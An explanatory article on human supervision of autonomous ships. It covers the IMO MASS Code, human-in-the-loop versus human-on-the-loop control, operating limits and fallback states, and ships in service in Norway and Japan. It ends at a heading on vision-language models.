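# Human oversight of autonomous ships: handing control from machine to human under time pressure

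## Autonomous ships and the people who oversee them

An autonomous ship, officially called a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The category includes both a container ship that steers itself past other traffic while its crew watch from the bridge and a survey boat with nobody aboard. In both cases, people must supervise the navigation system and take control when it cannot handle a situation. One of the main safety questions about such ships is whether people can do this at short notice after hours in which they did not need to act.

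### The conventional bridge

On an ordinary merchant ship, the master is in command of the ship and responsible for it at all times, even when asleep. Officers take turns as officer of the watch, commonly for four hours at a stretch. The officer of the watch checks the ship's position, follows the planned route, keeps track of traffic and decides when to alter course or speed. A lookout helps by watching and listening, especially at night. The officer calls the master when visibility worsens, traffic gets heavy or another ship does something unusual. Crews therefore already have a way to hand a difficult situation to someone who has not been following it. This differs from a handover by a machine because the officer who calls has been following the situation and can explain it while the master comes up to the bridge.

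Much of this work is already automatic, though the devices that do it do not choose manoeuvres. An autopilot holds a heading, or on many ships follows a track across the chart, but takes no account of other vessels. The radar tracks nearby ships and computes their courses and speeds. From these it works out how close each ship will pass if neither vessel changes course or speed (the closest point of approach) and how long remains until then. The officer sets limits, say one nautical mile and twelve minutes, and an alarm sounds when a ship falls inside both. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each are six nautical miles apart twelve minutes before they meet. The electronic chart has alarms for shallow water ahead and for straying off the track. If nobody on the bridge presses a button or moves for some minutes, another alarm sounds, first on the bridge and then in the cabins of the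 master or other officers.

COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means, and to go at a safe speed. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, each turns to starboard. When they cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship it is passing. The ship keeping its course may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other is not giving way, and must do so when the other can no longer avoid a collision alone. The rules contain few numbers. They call for action in ample time and for good seamanship, and leave the mariner to judge what those mean when, for example, three fishing boats are ahead and a ferry is coming out of harbour. This reliance on judgement makes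 the rules hard to turn into software.

### What the machine adds, and what is ashore

The working definitions come from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. An autonomous navigation system is one that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. The Code divides navigation into four parts: planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and carrying out and monitoring the route. An autopilot does part of the last, while an autonomous navigation system may do all four or only one. If the system handles situational awareness, it must monitor the surroundings continuously and predict how the situation will develop. If it handles avoidance, it must comply with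 COLREG, act in good time, and not steer out of one danger into another. The master must still approve the voyage plan and any change to it.

According to the preamble of the Code, a ship counts as a MASS when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform. More automation alone is not enough. The criterion is imprecise, because a radar alarm could fairly count as augmenting the lookout.

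A remote operations centre is a control room away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. It has desks with displays and dedicated controls, data and radio links to the ship and to ports and other traffic, locked doors, tamper-proof recording, and enough qualified staff. Under the Code, the remote operators must also be able to see things that an officer on a conventional bridge rarely has to wonder about: the state of the link, which systems they can control, where control lies at that moment, and whether the ship has left its operational envelope (the description of what the whole ship can and cannot safely do).

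Designers decide how much an operator ashore sees. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes the approach of SEAMLESS, a research project with Norwegian partners. In normal operation, the screens show only the most critical information so that one crew can watch several ships. If a ship runs into difficulty, an alert sounds and the screens switch to a full picture of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes some of them. Much of the scheme's risk comes from the limited display, because the operator has seen only the most critical information when an alert sounds.

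### Four degrees of autonomy, and why one label is not enough

Before it wrote the Code, IMO reviewed its existing rules to see how they would apply to such ships, and for that review it sorted them into four degrees of autonomy. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, gives them as follows:

1. Seafarers are aboard and run the ship, with automated systems to support their decisions.
2. People operate the ship from another location, and seafarers remain available on board.
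3. People operate the ship from another location, with no crew aboard.
4. The ship's own systems determine its actions without human direction.

The scale is still a useful shorthand, but it is a poor guide to oversight because a ship of the fourth degree may have an attentive supervisor ashore or none at all. The Code's chapters use modes of operation rather than the four degrees that Morgan says it covers. A mode of operation describes whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether there are people on board.

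Modes suit the way ships sail, because control can change during a voyage. A coastal cargo ship might leave the quay under its crew's control, switch to autonomous navigation in the open fairway, come under remote control for a narrow passage and return to the crew's control for berthing. On the four-degree scale, it would change category several times in an afternoon. Functions can also be handled differently at the same moment, with an engineer ashore looking after the machinery while an officer on the bridge looks after the traffic. The Code therefore calls for a concept of operations, a document that sets out who or what performs each function, who supervises it and from where, and the criteria for changing mode during the voyage. Each time the mode changes, someone may be mistaken about who has control.

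### Ships in service in late 2026

The best-known case is the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship in southern Norway. It carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Porsgrunn to the harbour at Brevik, which takes about an hour. Yara, the fertiliser company whose cargo it carries, says the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. The ship kept a crew after that, which Yara put down to regulatory issues. According to Kongsberg's *first electric autonomous ship*, the crew had five people at first and three in 2024, and was due to drop to two once the technician moved to the remote operations centre at Horten.

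Since then, shore-based supervision has expanded in stages. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025, two vessels per operator in October, and a trial with three from February 2026. The three were the *Yara Birkeland* and two ships belonging to the grocery group ASKO, the *Marit* and the *Therese*. On the first shift, the operator ashore worked with bridge teams who were still aboard. The *Marit* is meant to cross the Oslofjord with no crew, but in mid-2026, as Krogness reports, it had two people on board pending final approval. One post has already moved ashore. Three ships now sail without a chief engineer, and a single chief engineer oversees them from shore. The navigator's post is supposed to move next, then the captain's. This order makes sense because an engineer can often take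 a few minutes to respond to an engine fault, while a navigator may have to respond to a crossing ship sooner.

Japan has gone further with certification and has kept crews on its ships. The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to ease crew shortages and reduce accidents from human error, according to its *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). The programme's first ship in commercial service was the *Olympia Dream Seto*, a 65.56-metre ferry that carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. The foundation rates the ferry as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, meaning it can complete a voyage in designated waters without human intervention.

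The certificate behind that rating is for a ship with crew aboard. The Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) describes two inspections. A ship that has passed only the first must have humans involved in every task of the autonomous navigation system. A ship that has passed the second may sail autonomously with only its crew aboard, without the system's developers. On the ferry, experienced crew stay aboard and can override the system by hand in an emergency, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. A demonstration in December 2025 also had a shore centre, in a mobile unit at the port, but The Nippon Foundation describes the centre's work as analysing the weather and watching the ship's equipment for faults. JST reported that the ferry's operator meant to use the autonomous functions in full only when the crew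 knew the system better.

The *Genbu*, a new coastal container ship of 134.9 metres, is part of the same programme. It passed its inspection in January 2026, and on 25 March the container ship *Mikage* became the last of the programme's four ships to pass (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). The *Genbu* is about twice as long as the ferry and sails under the same system of certificates, so again someone on board is the first to deal with a problem.

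Some survey and surveillance vessels already operate with nobody aboard. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed, is operated remotely. Krogness puts the reduction in crew at 75%, which leaves a quarter of the people still working elsewhere. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs several uncrewed vessels at a time on coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Its operators watch from a control centre ashore and intervene when required. This is the company's own account, in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, and it gives no figure for how often operators intervene.

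In these cases, the larger ships carrying cargo or passengers keep a navigator or crew aboard, while the vessels with nobody on the bridge are small or do specialised work. People ashore have almost no commercial experience of rescuing a large cargo ship with nobody aboard.

### The MASS Code and its timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July (IMO, 2026). The Code is non-mandatory, so governments can try it before it binds anyone. It sets the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and supplements the existing treaties. COLREG applies in full. The ship needs a certificate, the remote operations centre needs one for each ship it operates, and one human master, aboard or ashore, is responsible for the ship at any given time. The Code also covers transferring control and a predefined fallback state for when the ship can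 no longer stay within its limits.

The Code applies only to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. That chapter generally applies to ships on international voyages and exempts cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage. IMO has put off deciding about passenger ships, so the Japanese ferry is outside the Code. The Norwegian and Japanese cargo ships sail domestic routes and fall mainly under national rules. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

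A mandatory version is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

Between the two versions comes an experience-building phase, in which governments and industry are to report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The Committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group did not have time to discuss a framework. The next session will take that up when it meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, the Code has been in effect for five months with no agreed form for reporting experience with it. Saudi Arabia had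 proposed that the Code include human-automation interaction, a subject that matters a good deal for oversight, but the Committee decided that the experience-building phase was the better place to consider it.

### The hard cases come to the human

Experience on conventional ships already gives reason to worry about people as supervisors. In its annual report of July 2025, the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch wrote that significant collisions between merchant ships showed no sign of declining. It added that humans are poor monitors who find other ways to occupy themselves when they have too little to do, and that they can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to trouble. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) quotes these findings to argue for digital watchkeepers. The findings do support giving more of the watch to machines, but they raise equal doubts about any plan that relies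 on a person to monitor the machine.

An autonomous ship handles routine work itself, such as sailing in open water or light traffic and avoiding ships that follow COLREG, and hands the hard cases to a human, often late. After a long spell with nothing to do, the human must deal with a sensor that has failed in fog, or a ship that should give way but keeps coming. If two ships are closing at half a mile a minute and the alert comes when they are three miles apart, the human has six minutes before the collision, and less than that to make a turn that would avoid it.

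## Human in the loop and human on the loop

When an autonomous ship has a human in the loop, the machine's action requires a human decision before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can intervene. The two arrangements differ in what happens if the human does nothing. Suppose the navigation system calculates that a turn of 30 degrees to starboard will clear a crossing ferry. If nobody touches the controls, the ship holds its course when the human is in the loop and turns when the human is on the loop.

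A factory robot can stand still while it waits for permission, but a ship keeps moving towards a ferry at 15 knots. An inattentive human in the loop can therefore cause a collision by failing to approve the right manoeuvre in time, whereas a human on the loop who isn't paying attention lets the machine carry out a wrong turn. Which danger is greater depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often the human is slow.

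### Applying the test to each part of an action

IMO's MASS Code divides a control action into four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and implementing the decision. A system may wait for a person at some parts and not at others. Radar and cameras acquire information whether or not anyone is looking at the screen. Software can compute passing distances by itself, though a designer could make it wait for a person to say whether a faint echo is a buoy or a kayak. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which the system detects a risky encounter, selects a manoeuvre and alerts the supervisor, who either approves the manoeuvre or takes control of the vessel. The system waits only before implementation, but that is enough to put the supervisor in the loop, because the system cannot carry out the manoeuvre without approval.

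Human approval is a safeguard only when the system proposes something to approve. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) separates four cases: the system detects a problem and proposes a solution that the operator approves, it proposes a solution that the operator rejects, it detects a problem but has no solution to offer, or only the operator notices the problem. If the radar misses a wooden fishing boat, the system proposes nothing, and the ship sails on unless an operator who is already watching intervenes. A human in the loop for decisions therefore still has to monitor detection.

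The Code treats voyage planning and collision avoidance differently. The master must approve the voyage plan and every change to it, so planning has a human in the loop. The provisions on avoiding collisions do not mention approval. Instead, the Code calls for an override that is simple to operate, independent of the system it controls and able to give a person control immediately, which suits a human on the loop. The boundary between planning and collision avoidance is unclear. The system may stray from the planned route within preset limits, and it should alert the master when circumstances call for a deviation from the plan. A 30-degree turn held for ten minutes at 15 knots takes a ship 1.25 nautical miles off its track. The Code does not specify whether that is a deviation, which calls for an alert, or a change of plan, which needs approval.

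Labels on certificates do not help much either. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), the rules of an American society that inspects and certifies ships, use almost the same four steps. If a human still shares in the decision or the action, ABS calls the function semi-autonomous. But ABS considers this distinction too fine for certification, so it gives these functions the same notation, AUTONOMOUS, as functions in which the machine does everything. A reader of the certificate therefore cannot tell whether the ship would turn by itself.

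### The ISO operating modes

ISO's vocabulary for autonomous ships, *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022), defines four modes in which crew or remote operators can work. The modes differ in how closely the operator influences what the ship does.

| Mode | What the operator does | Example | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic control | Gives instructions to the whole fleet | Rules like a master's standing orders | Ships follow the existing instructions: on the loop |
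| Tactical control | Influences the machine's conclusions for a particular purpose | Raising the minimum passing distance and letting the system plan the turn | The system plans with the old value: on the loop |
| Direct control | Sets a specific function or parameter | Moving a waypoint, or steering the ship remotely | Depends on who has the function (see below) |
| Monitoring | Watches without influencing any necessary process | Turning a camera to see better | The machine's actions go ahead: on the loop, if the operator can change mode |

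Direct control includes cases on both sides of the distinction between human in the loop and human on the loop. An operator who moves a waypoint was on the loop until then, and is correcting a choice the ship's system would otherwise have made. Once the operator has taken over the steering, the system no longer proposes or executes turns, and the operator's last order stands until they give another.

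Monitoring must include the ability to change mode, because a person who can only watch the ship is a spectator. ISO also has no separate mode for approving or rejecting a proposed action, which is what most people mean by a human in the loop. An operator can therefore report the correct ISO mode without making clear whether the ship will wait for permission before its next turn.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated ship entering a harbour whose layout makes berthing difficult. The operator ashore helps by influencing the automation or, if necessary, by controlling individual functions remotely. As the mode changes during the approach, what happens if the operator does nothing can change too.

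### Four hard cases

When an officer is alone on watch with the autopilot on, the autopilot keeps steering unless the officer intervenes, so the officer is on the loop for steering. The officer does all of the collision avoidance, with no machine action to approve or stop. The Rhine navigation commission, CCNR, makes the same division in its scale for inland vessels, under which a boatmaster with steering assistance is expected to perform all the remaining navigation tasks.

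Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, classify the autopilot by whether the officer can trust it. They call it autonomous when the officer knows there is nothing to hit for a sufficient time ahead. They call it automatic when there are obstacles around, because the officer must keep checking. It becomes autonomous again if an anti-collision radar will alert the officer early enough. This classification is a useful guide to when an officer may look away, but the radar only gives an alert, so in all three situations only the officer can turn the ship.

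A collision-avoidance system might display a proposed turn, a 60-second countdown and a veto button. If nobody presses the button, the ship turns when the countdown ends, so the human is on the loop, even though the display looks like a request for approval. If the software instead cancelled the proposal at zero unless someone accepted it, the human would be in the loop, although the screen would look nearly identical.

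Rødseth and Wennersberg, by contrast, hold that an operator with a veto is still in control and that such a system is not autonomous. On the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, they see the human as effectively in control up to level six, roughly the level at which the operator has a veto. This view is fair for an operator who reads every proposal. The do-nothing test is more cautious because it also covers an operator who cannot use the veto while busy with another ship or cut off by a failed radio link.

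The length of the countdown matters too. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the ships come half a nautical mile closer in 60 seconds. A five-second countdown would preserve most of that distance, but it would do little more than announce the turn. The operator could still override the system after the turn had begun, but a half-finished turn is hard for the other ship to interpret, and COLREG warns against a succession of small alterations.

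A master asleep on board is a reserve, neither in the loop nor on it. On an ocean passage, a ship might navigate itself through the night and sound an alarm if it needed the master. *Learning to Swim*, a paper from the B ZERO project, describes specifications for a bridge that needs no watch for eight hours. The ship manoeuvres while the master sleeps, so the master is not in the loop. A human on the loop is supposed to be watching, so nobody is on the loop until the alarm has woken the master and the master has grasped the situation.

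Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest a response time of perhaps 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and less than a minute for an operator in a control centre, though both figures are judgements, not measurements on ships. In a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, the classification society DNV GL lists a risk control requiring operators to be able to muster at the bridge when needed. This is sensible, but it addresses how fast help arrives and does not put anyone on watch in the meantime.

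The last case is an operator who must approve proposals faster than he or she can check them. Suppose a proposal arrives every 40 seconds and a proper check takes a minute. In ten minutes, 15 proposals arrive and the operator can check ten. The operator must either let the other five lapse, which leaves ships on courses that the machine has flagged as unsafe, or approve them unread. Most operators would probably approve them, because the machine is usually right.

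### When approval becomes supervision

An operator who approves every proposal unread is still formally in the loop, because nothing happens without a click, but the click no longer depends on whether the proposal is sound. Suppose two proposals in every hundred are bad. An operator who checks them and catches half the bad ones lets one bad manoeuvre through. An operator who approves everything unread lets both through, as many as if there were no approval step, and delays every good manoeuvre. The click also leaves a record that a human decided, which may matter when someone has to assign legal responsibility. Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* describes human control without the right conditions as "symbolic rather than operational".

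Even an operator with plenty of time cannot approve everything the machine decides. Jose and colleagues used a planner that follows its chosen trajectory for five seconds and then computes a new one, or 720 an hour. The operator can only approve a manoeuvre as a whole. The machine must then be free to adjust it, and the human is on the loop for those adjustments. Designers need to decide beforehand which adjustments require a new approval, such as when the other ship slows down and the approved turn grows from 30 degrees to 50.

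A company could check whether its operators review the machine's proposals before approving them. IMO's Code calls for logs detailed enough to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions. If the logs also show when each proposal appeared and when the operator accepted it, the company can identify approvals given too quickly for anyone to have read the proposal. A rejection rate near zero is weaker evidence, since the machine's proposals may simply be good. A better test would be to include some bad proposals in a simulator session and count how many the operator rejects.

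### What each arrangement demands of the human

A human in the loop slows every decision, including those the machine got right. The operator has to notice the proposal, take in the traffic, compare the proposed turn with their own choice, and confirm. Jose and colleagues tried to make this easier with explanations that answer "why this manoeuvre and not that one?". Their planner gives each candidate trajectory a penalty for each of seven components, such as collision risk, breach of COLREG and deviation from the planned course, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. The software then compares the chosen trajectory with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. It finds the component on which the chosen trajectory is better by the largest margin and expresses it in a navigator's terms, such as a passing distance or a COLREG rule number.

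A weakness of this method is that it explains a choice using only the components on which the chosen trajectory is better. Suppose the proposed turn scores 2 for collision risk and 3 for deviation, and the alternative scores 6 and 1. The planner picks the proposed turn because its total is lower (5 against 7), and the explanation mentions the lower collision risk but not the larger deviation. An operator who must decide whether to reject the turn therefore sees only the argument for it. The explanation also relies on the machine's own picture of the traffic, so it can be consistent with that picture and still be wrong about a boat that the sensors missed.

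Four experienced deck officers tried the explanations in simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several. The explanations helped them understand the system's aims and were most valuable with several vessels, but could also add to their mental workload. The researchers suggest showing the explanations on demand or only in some situations. The study was small and exploratory, and the simulated system had perfect data on every vessel's position, so the study could not test how an approver copes with a missed detection.

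A human on the loop does not delay a correct manoeuvre, but must keep watching through long periods when nothing needs doing and awareness tends to fade. Judging when to step in is also difficult, because a ship that will turn in two minutes looks just like a ship that will not turn at all. An officer who would have turned by now has to decide whether the machine is wrong or just turning later. Stepping in early may spoil a sound manoeuvre, while waiting leaves less room for a different one. It would help if the screen showed the machine's next planned manoeuvre and its timing.

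Rødseth and Wennersberg want the automation to alert the operator when it needs attention, leaving the operator free for other work until then, rather than have one operator continuously watch one ship. ABS allows for continuous supervision, periodic supervision at set intervals and supervision only as needed. If checks are 15 minutes apart, a ship at 15 knots covers 3.75 nautical miles between them. Supervision as needed spares people a tedious job that they do badly, but it depends on the automation detecting in time that it cannot handle a situation. If it fails to detect a fishing boat, it will not alert the operator, and nobody else will be watching.

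### A Danish design built around watchkeeping rules

Dittmann and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Surface Vessel with Remote Human on the Loop*, started from the duties of the officer of the watch under STCW, the international convention on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers. In their design, the vessel's sensors and software do much of the lookout and navigation, and an officer ashore helps in situations that the automation cannot handle alone. To help, the officer needs enough information from the vessel to understand the situation. The officer is on the loop because the vessel goes on navigating if the officer does nothing.

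IMO's MASS Code, adopted five years later, allows such arrangements. A government may treat the remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the STCW rules on watchkeeping can also apply to remote operators. Crew and remote operators may share a watch if the lines of authority are clear. The Code also calls for watchkeeping duties designed to keep people attentive, but does not specify how to do this.

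Fitting the role to these rules is useful because the officer's duties are already written down and officers already train for them. The fit is imperfect, though, because when software does most of the watch, the officer ashore is more like the master, whom STCW requires the officer of the watch to call when in any doubt. Designers have to replace doubt with conditions that software can measure, such as visibility below a set distance or a vessel whose movements the tracker cannot predict.

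## Operating limits, calls for help and fallback states

IMO's MASS Code sets limits for automation at two levels. Each autonomous or remotely operated system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which that system can work as intended. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope. A ship can therefore lose the use of one system and still be within its operational envelope, if its designers planned for the loss.

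### From design domain to contingency plan

A design domain covers conditions outside the ship, such as wind, wave height and location, and conditions inside it, such as a failed component. The envelope includes the design domains of all relevant systems and adds limits for the whole ship: where it may sail, how much traffic and what weather it can handle, where it has radio coverage, and which tasks people perform. For example, the Code's model for a concept of operations suggests capping the number of ships within six nautical miles, though it leaves the number blank.

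For example, a 90-metre coastal cargo ship might be sailing at 12 knots with nobody aboard and an operator ashore. (The figures are invented, but the sequence follows the Code.) The ship detects traffic with cameras and one radar. The cameras' design domain requires visibility of at least two nautical miles. The ship's envelope permits lower visibility, as long as the radar works and the ship goes no faster than 7 knots.

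Fog cuts visibility to half a mile, which puts the cameras outside their design domain, so the ship slows to 7 knots and continues on radar. It is now in a degraded state, a deviation from normal operation that could lead to a fallback state. But it is still inside its envelope, and the Code's staffing rules count degraded states as part of normal operation. An operator could therefore be looking after several ships in this condition during a watch officially classed as normal.

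Twenty minutes later the radar fails. The ship can no longer detect traffic reliably, so it is outside its envelope and must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. In this case, the ship slows to 3 knots, sounds its fog signal and follows a surveyed track to a waiting area half a mile outside the fairway, where thrusters hold it in position. Getting there takes ten minutes, during which the ship depends on others to detect and avoid it. When the fog lifts or a technician restores the radar, the ship is back within its envelope and can resume the voyage.

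Suppose instead that a thruster fails in the waiting area and the tide starts to carry the ship towards a shoal. The ship can't maintain its fallback state, so a contingency plan begins. The plan might be to drop the anchor, warn the local traffic service and call a tug.

The Code also defines an unsafe state, in which a system is outside the envelope but not in a fallback state. On a strict reading, the example ship is in this state from the moment the radar fails until the ship enters its fallback state. The length of this period matters a good deal, but the Code sets no limit on it.

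Other documents use these terms differently. JSTRA's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, a Japanese manual, treats countermeasures for a system that has left its design domain as part of fallback, so the fog alone could count as a reason for fallback. The Code uses the term loosely in its chapter on system design, where a system that keeps working at reduced performance is in a "fallback state". DNV GL's study for EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, used the term "Minimum Risk Condition" for the safer state and described the boundaries between it and normal and abnormal operation for a short-route passenger ship, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship. An operator who hears that a ship is "in fallback" should know which usage the company follows, because the ship may be continuing slowly or may have abandoned its voyage.

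### When the system must alert someone

The Code gives examples of conditions that should trigger an alert on an autonomous or remotely operated ship:

- The ship enters a fallback state, or the system recognises that it needs to.
- The ship leaves its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state.
- Equipment fails in a way that affects the ship's functions or greatly increases the risk, for instance by removing a backup.
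- A critical system is outside its design domain or about to leave it.
- The remote operations centre has a fault of its own, such as a power, software or communication failure.

An alert that a system is about to leave its design domain is especially useful because it can arrive before anything has gone wrong. The operator of the example ship could start looking at the traffic as visibility drops towards two miles, while the cameras still work. But the Code sets no minimum lead time, so a warning a few seconds ahead would satisfy its wording.

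The worst alert an operator can receive is that the ship cannot enter a fallback state. The automation has no planned responses left, and the operator takes over a ship that is already in an unsafe state. This is a forced handover, in which the human can neither refuse nor postpone control while a hazard is already developing. The Code's arrangement avoids forced handovers only as long as the fallback works.

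The general rules on alerts build on IMO's existing standards for ships' bridges. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and designers should keep alerts few, especially high-priority ones. An audible alert should lead the operator to the station that handles the function concerned. Only the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge the alert, though other stations may display it. The master should receive alerts at all times. When an emergency alarm goes off, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

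Each alert should also contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. "Radar failure" is an accurate alert for the example ship, but an operator who has forgotten about the fog may think the ship still has one working sensor when it has none. A better alert would report that the ship can no longer detect traffic, that it is slowing to 3 knots and that it will reach the waiting area in ten minutes.

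### Failures that trigger no alert

A limit is useful only if the system can detect when it has been crossed, and under the Code every autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to do this. Detection is sometimes easy, as when a visibility sensor measures the fog or a radar that has lost power reports a fault. The system then alerts the operator and, if necessary, the ship enters a fallback state.

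In a silent failure, the system can no longer cope but does not detect this, so it raises no alert and continues to navigate. Suppose the example ship's radar loses sensitivity but keeps running, and its self-test misses the fault. The display still shows large ships but not small wooden boats, so the operator sees empty water where there is a boat. A silent failure of a position receiver contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995.

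Designs that rely on the software to request help do not work when the software fails silently, because it decides whether to ask using the same faulty information. Suppose a fleet meets 100 situations that its software cannot handle, and the software detects 90 of them. If operators resolve 80 of those 90, the remaining 20 situations end badly or turn out well only by luck. Better training, clearer displays and longer warnings could reduce the 20 to ten at best, because operators are not called about the ten that the software misses. Fallback states do not help with those ten either, since the same detection has to trigger them.

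One partial remedy is out-of-distribution detection, in which a separate monitor compares incoming data with the system's training data and raises an alert if they differ too much. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), such monitors need to cover the sensor data, the wider context, the flow of data, the model itself (its delays, for example) and its outputs. The review describes a maritime monitor that can warn slightly ahead of time because one neural network predicts the vessel's next state and another judges whether that state would be unfamiliar. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) tested a monitor on a vessel making zigzags, turns and random manoeuvres under various disturbances, and found that the monitor performed well on types of manoeuvre it had not seen in training.

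These results are encouraging for faults that change how a vessel moves, such as a damaged rudder. They provide little evidence about the wooden boat, which doesn't affect the ship's motion until the two collide.

Another check is to compare sensors that fail in different ways. Most large ships broadcast their position by radio. If a broadcast places a ferry two miles ahead and the radar shows nothing there, one of them is wrong, and the system can raise an alert. The wooden boat probably carries no transmitter, but the system would have detected the radar fault from the missing ferry before the boat came near. The Code's chapter on risk assessment supports this approach, calling for protective layers that are mainly independent of one another and for attention to events that can affect several systems at once. For example, a power fault might disable both the cameras and the radar.

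### Fallback instead of a forced handover

A fallback state gives the ship something safe to do if nobody answers its call for help. The operator can still take over, and often should, but the ship's safety over the next few minutes does not depend on it. The fallback must not create an intolerable risk, and it must keep the situation from getting worse. The Code requires designers to define and risk-assess each fallback in advance and to make it testable. If the risk assessment shows a need, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. The machinery must be able to support the fallback even when the radio link is down. The ship's certificate comes with a record of each fallback, the conditions that trigger it and, if there are several, the order in which the ship tries them.

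Designers also have to decide whether the ship should ask for help before it acts. IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), a submission to IMO from the international association of classification societies, supported a definition of a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that the system performs automatically, for example when the operator does not respond to a takeover request. In that example the request comes first, so if the system waited 60 seconds for an answer, the cargo ship at 12 knots would travel 370 metres before the manoeuvre began.

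The adopted Code does not define a minimal risk manoeuvre. A ship that leaves its operating envelope should enter a fallback state and notify the crew and remote operators at the same time, without waiting for a reply. Not waiting is better when the fallback is harmless, because a false alarm then causes only some delay. It is less attractive when the fallback could surprise other ships, so before a sudden stop in a busy fairway, it may be worth giving the operator ten seconds to object.

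### What a ship can do while it waits

For cars, the usual fallback is to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the road-vehicle standard SAE J3016, which defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. The paper adds that this is not a safe state if the remaining risk is too high. This matters more at sea, because water and wind keep moving a ship after its engine stops.

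**Stopping** reduces the force of any collision and gives people time to respond. But a cargo ship at full speed can need ten or more ship lengths to stop, or about half a nautical mile for a 90-metre ship. Once stopped, the ship drifts, and a current of 1.5 knots would carry it another half mile in 20 minutes, perhaps onto a shoal. It also loses steering, because a rudder works only when water flows past it. In a narrow fairway, it may block ships that cannot stop in time. Under COLREG, a ship that has stopped but not anchored still counts as under way, so it may have to give way to others. The MASS Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

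**Slowing down** is usually a milder fallback. Halving the speed doubles the time until the ship reaches a fixed hazard ahead. With moving traffic, the effect depends on where each vessel is heading. If a ferry has altered course to pass behind the ship, slowing down may put the ship back in the ferry's path. This is one reason COLREG requires a ship that does not have to give way to keep its speed. Wind also pushes a slow ship off its track more easily.

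**Holding position** with thrusters keeps the ship from drifting, but it needs power and reliable position data. It suits the radar failure in the example, because the ship still has both. It is impossible after a total power failure, and if the satellite position is false, the thrusters may push the ship steadily towards the wrong place.

**Anchoring** can hold a ship without power or software, so it makes a good last resort. The water must be shallow enough, the seabed must be firm enough and free of cables and pipelines, and the ship must be moving slowly when the anchor drops. The Code calls for anchors that the ship or a remote operator can release during a fallback or an emergency.

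**Following a safe track**, a route already checked for depth, keeps the ship from running aground and makes its movements easy for others to predict. It is a sensible response to a lost radio link when the sensors still work. If the sensors have failed, the ship moves through traffic without being able to detect other vessels.

**Turning away** increases the ship's distance from a known hazard, such as a burning vessel. The system must have the hazard's position, and the turn may lead towards shallow water or another ship. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) presents a planner that considers collision and grounding together, but it also cites a recent survey that left open which risk measure autonomous systems should use. Planners that use different measures could therefore rate different turns as safest in the same situation.

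*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) points out that COLREG does not specify what minimising risk means in an emergency, or what would make a ship's state safe indefinitely. Planners for cars and aircraft can search for indefinitely safe states and steer towards them. Even slowing down is not always the cautious option for a ship. The same paper describes an emergency in which a short burst of speed would resolve the danger, while steering behind the other vessel would be an unnecessarily long detour.

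### A vision-language model that picks the manoeuvre

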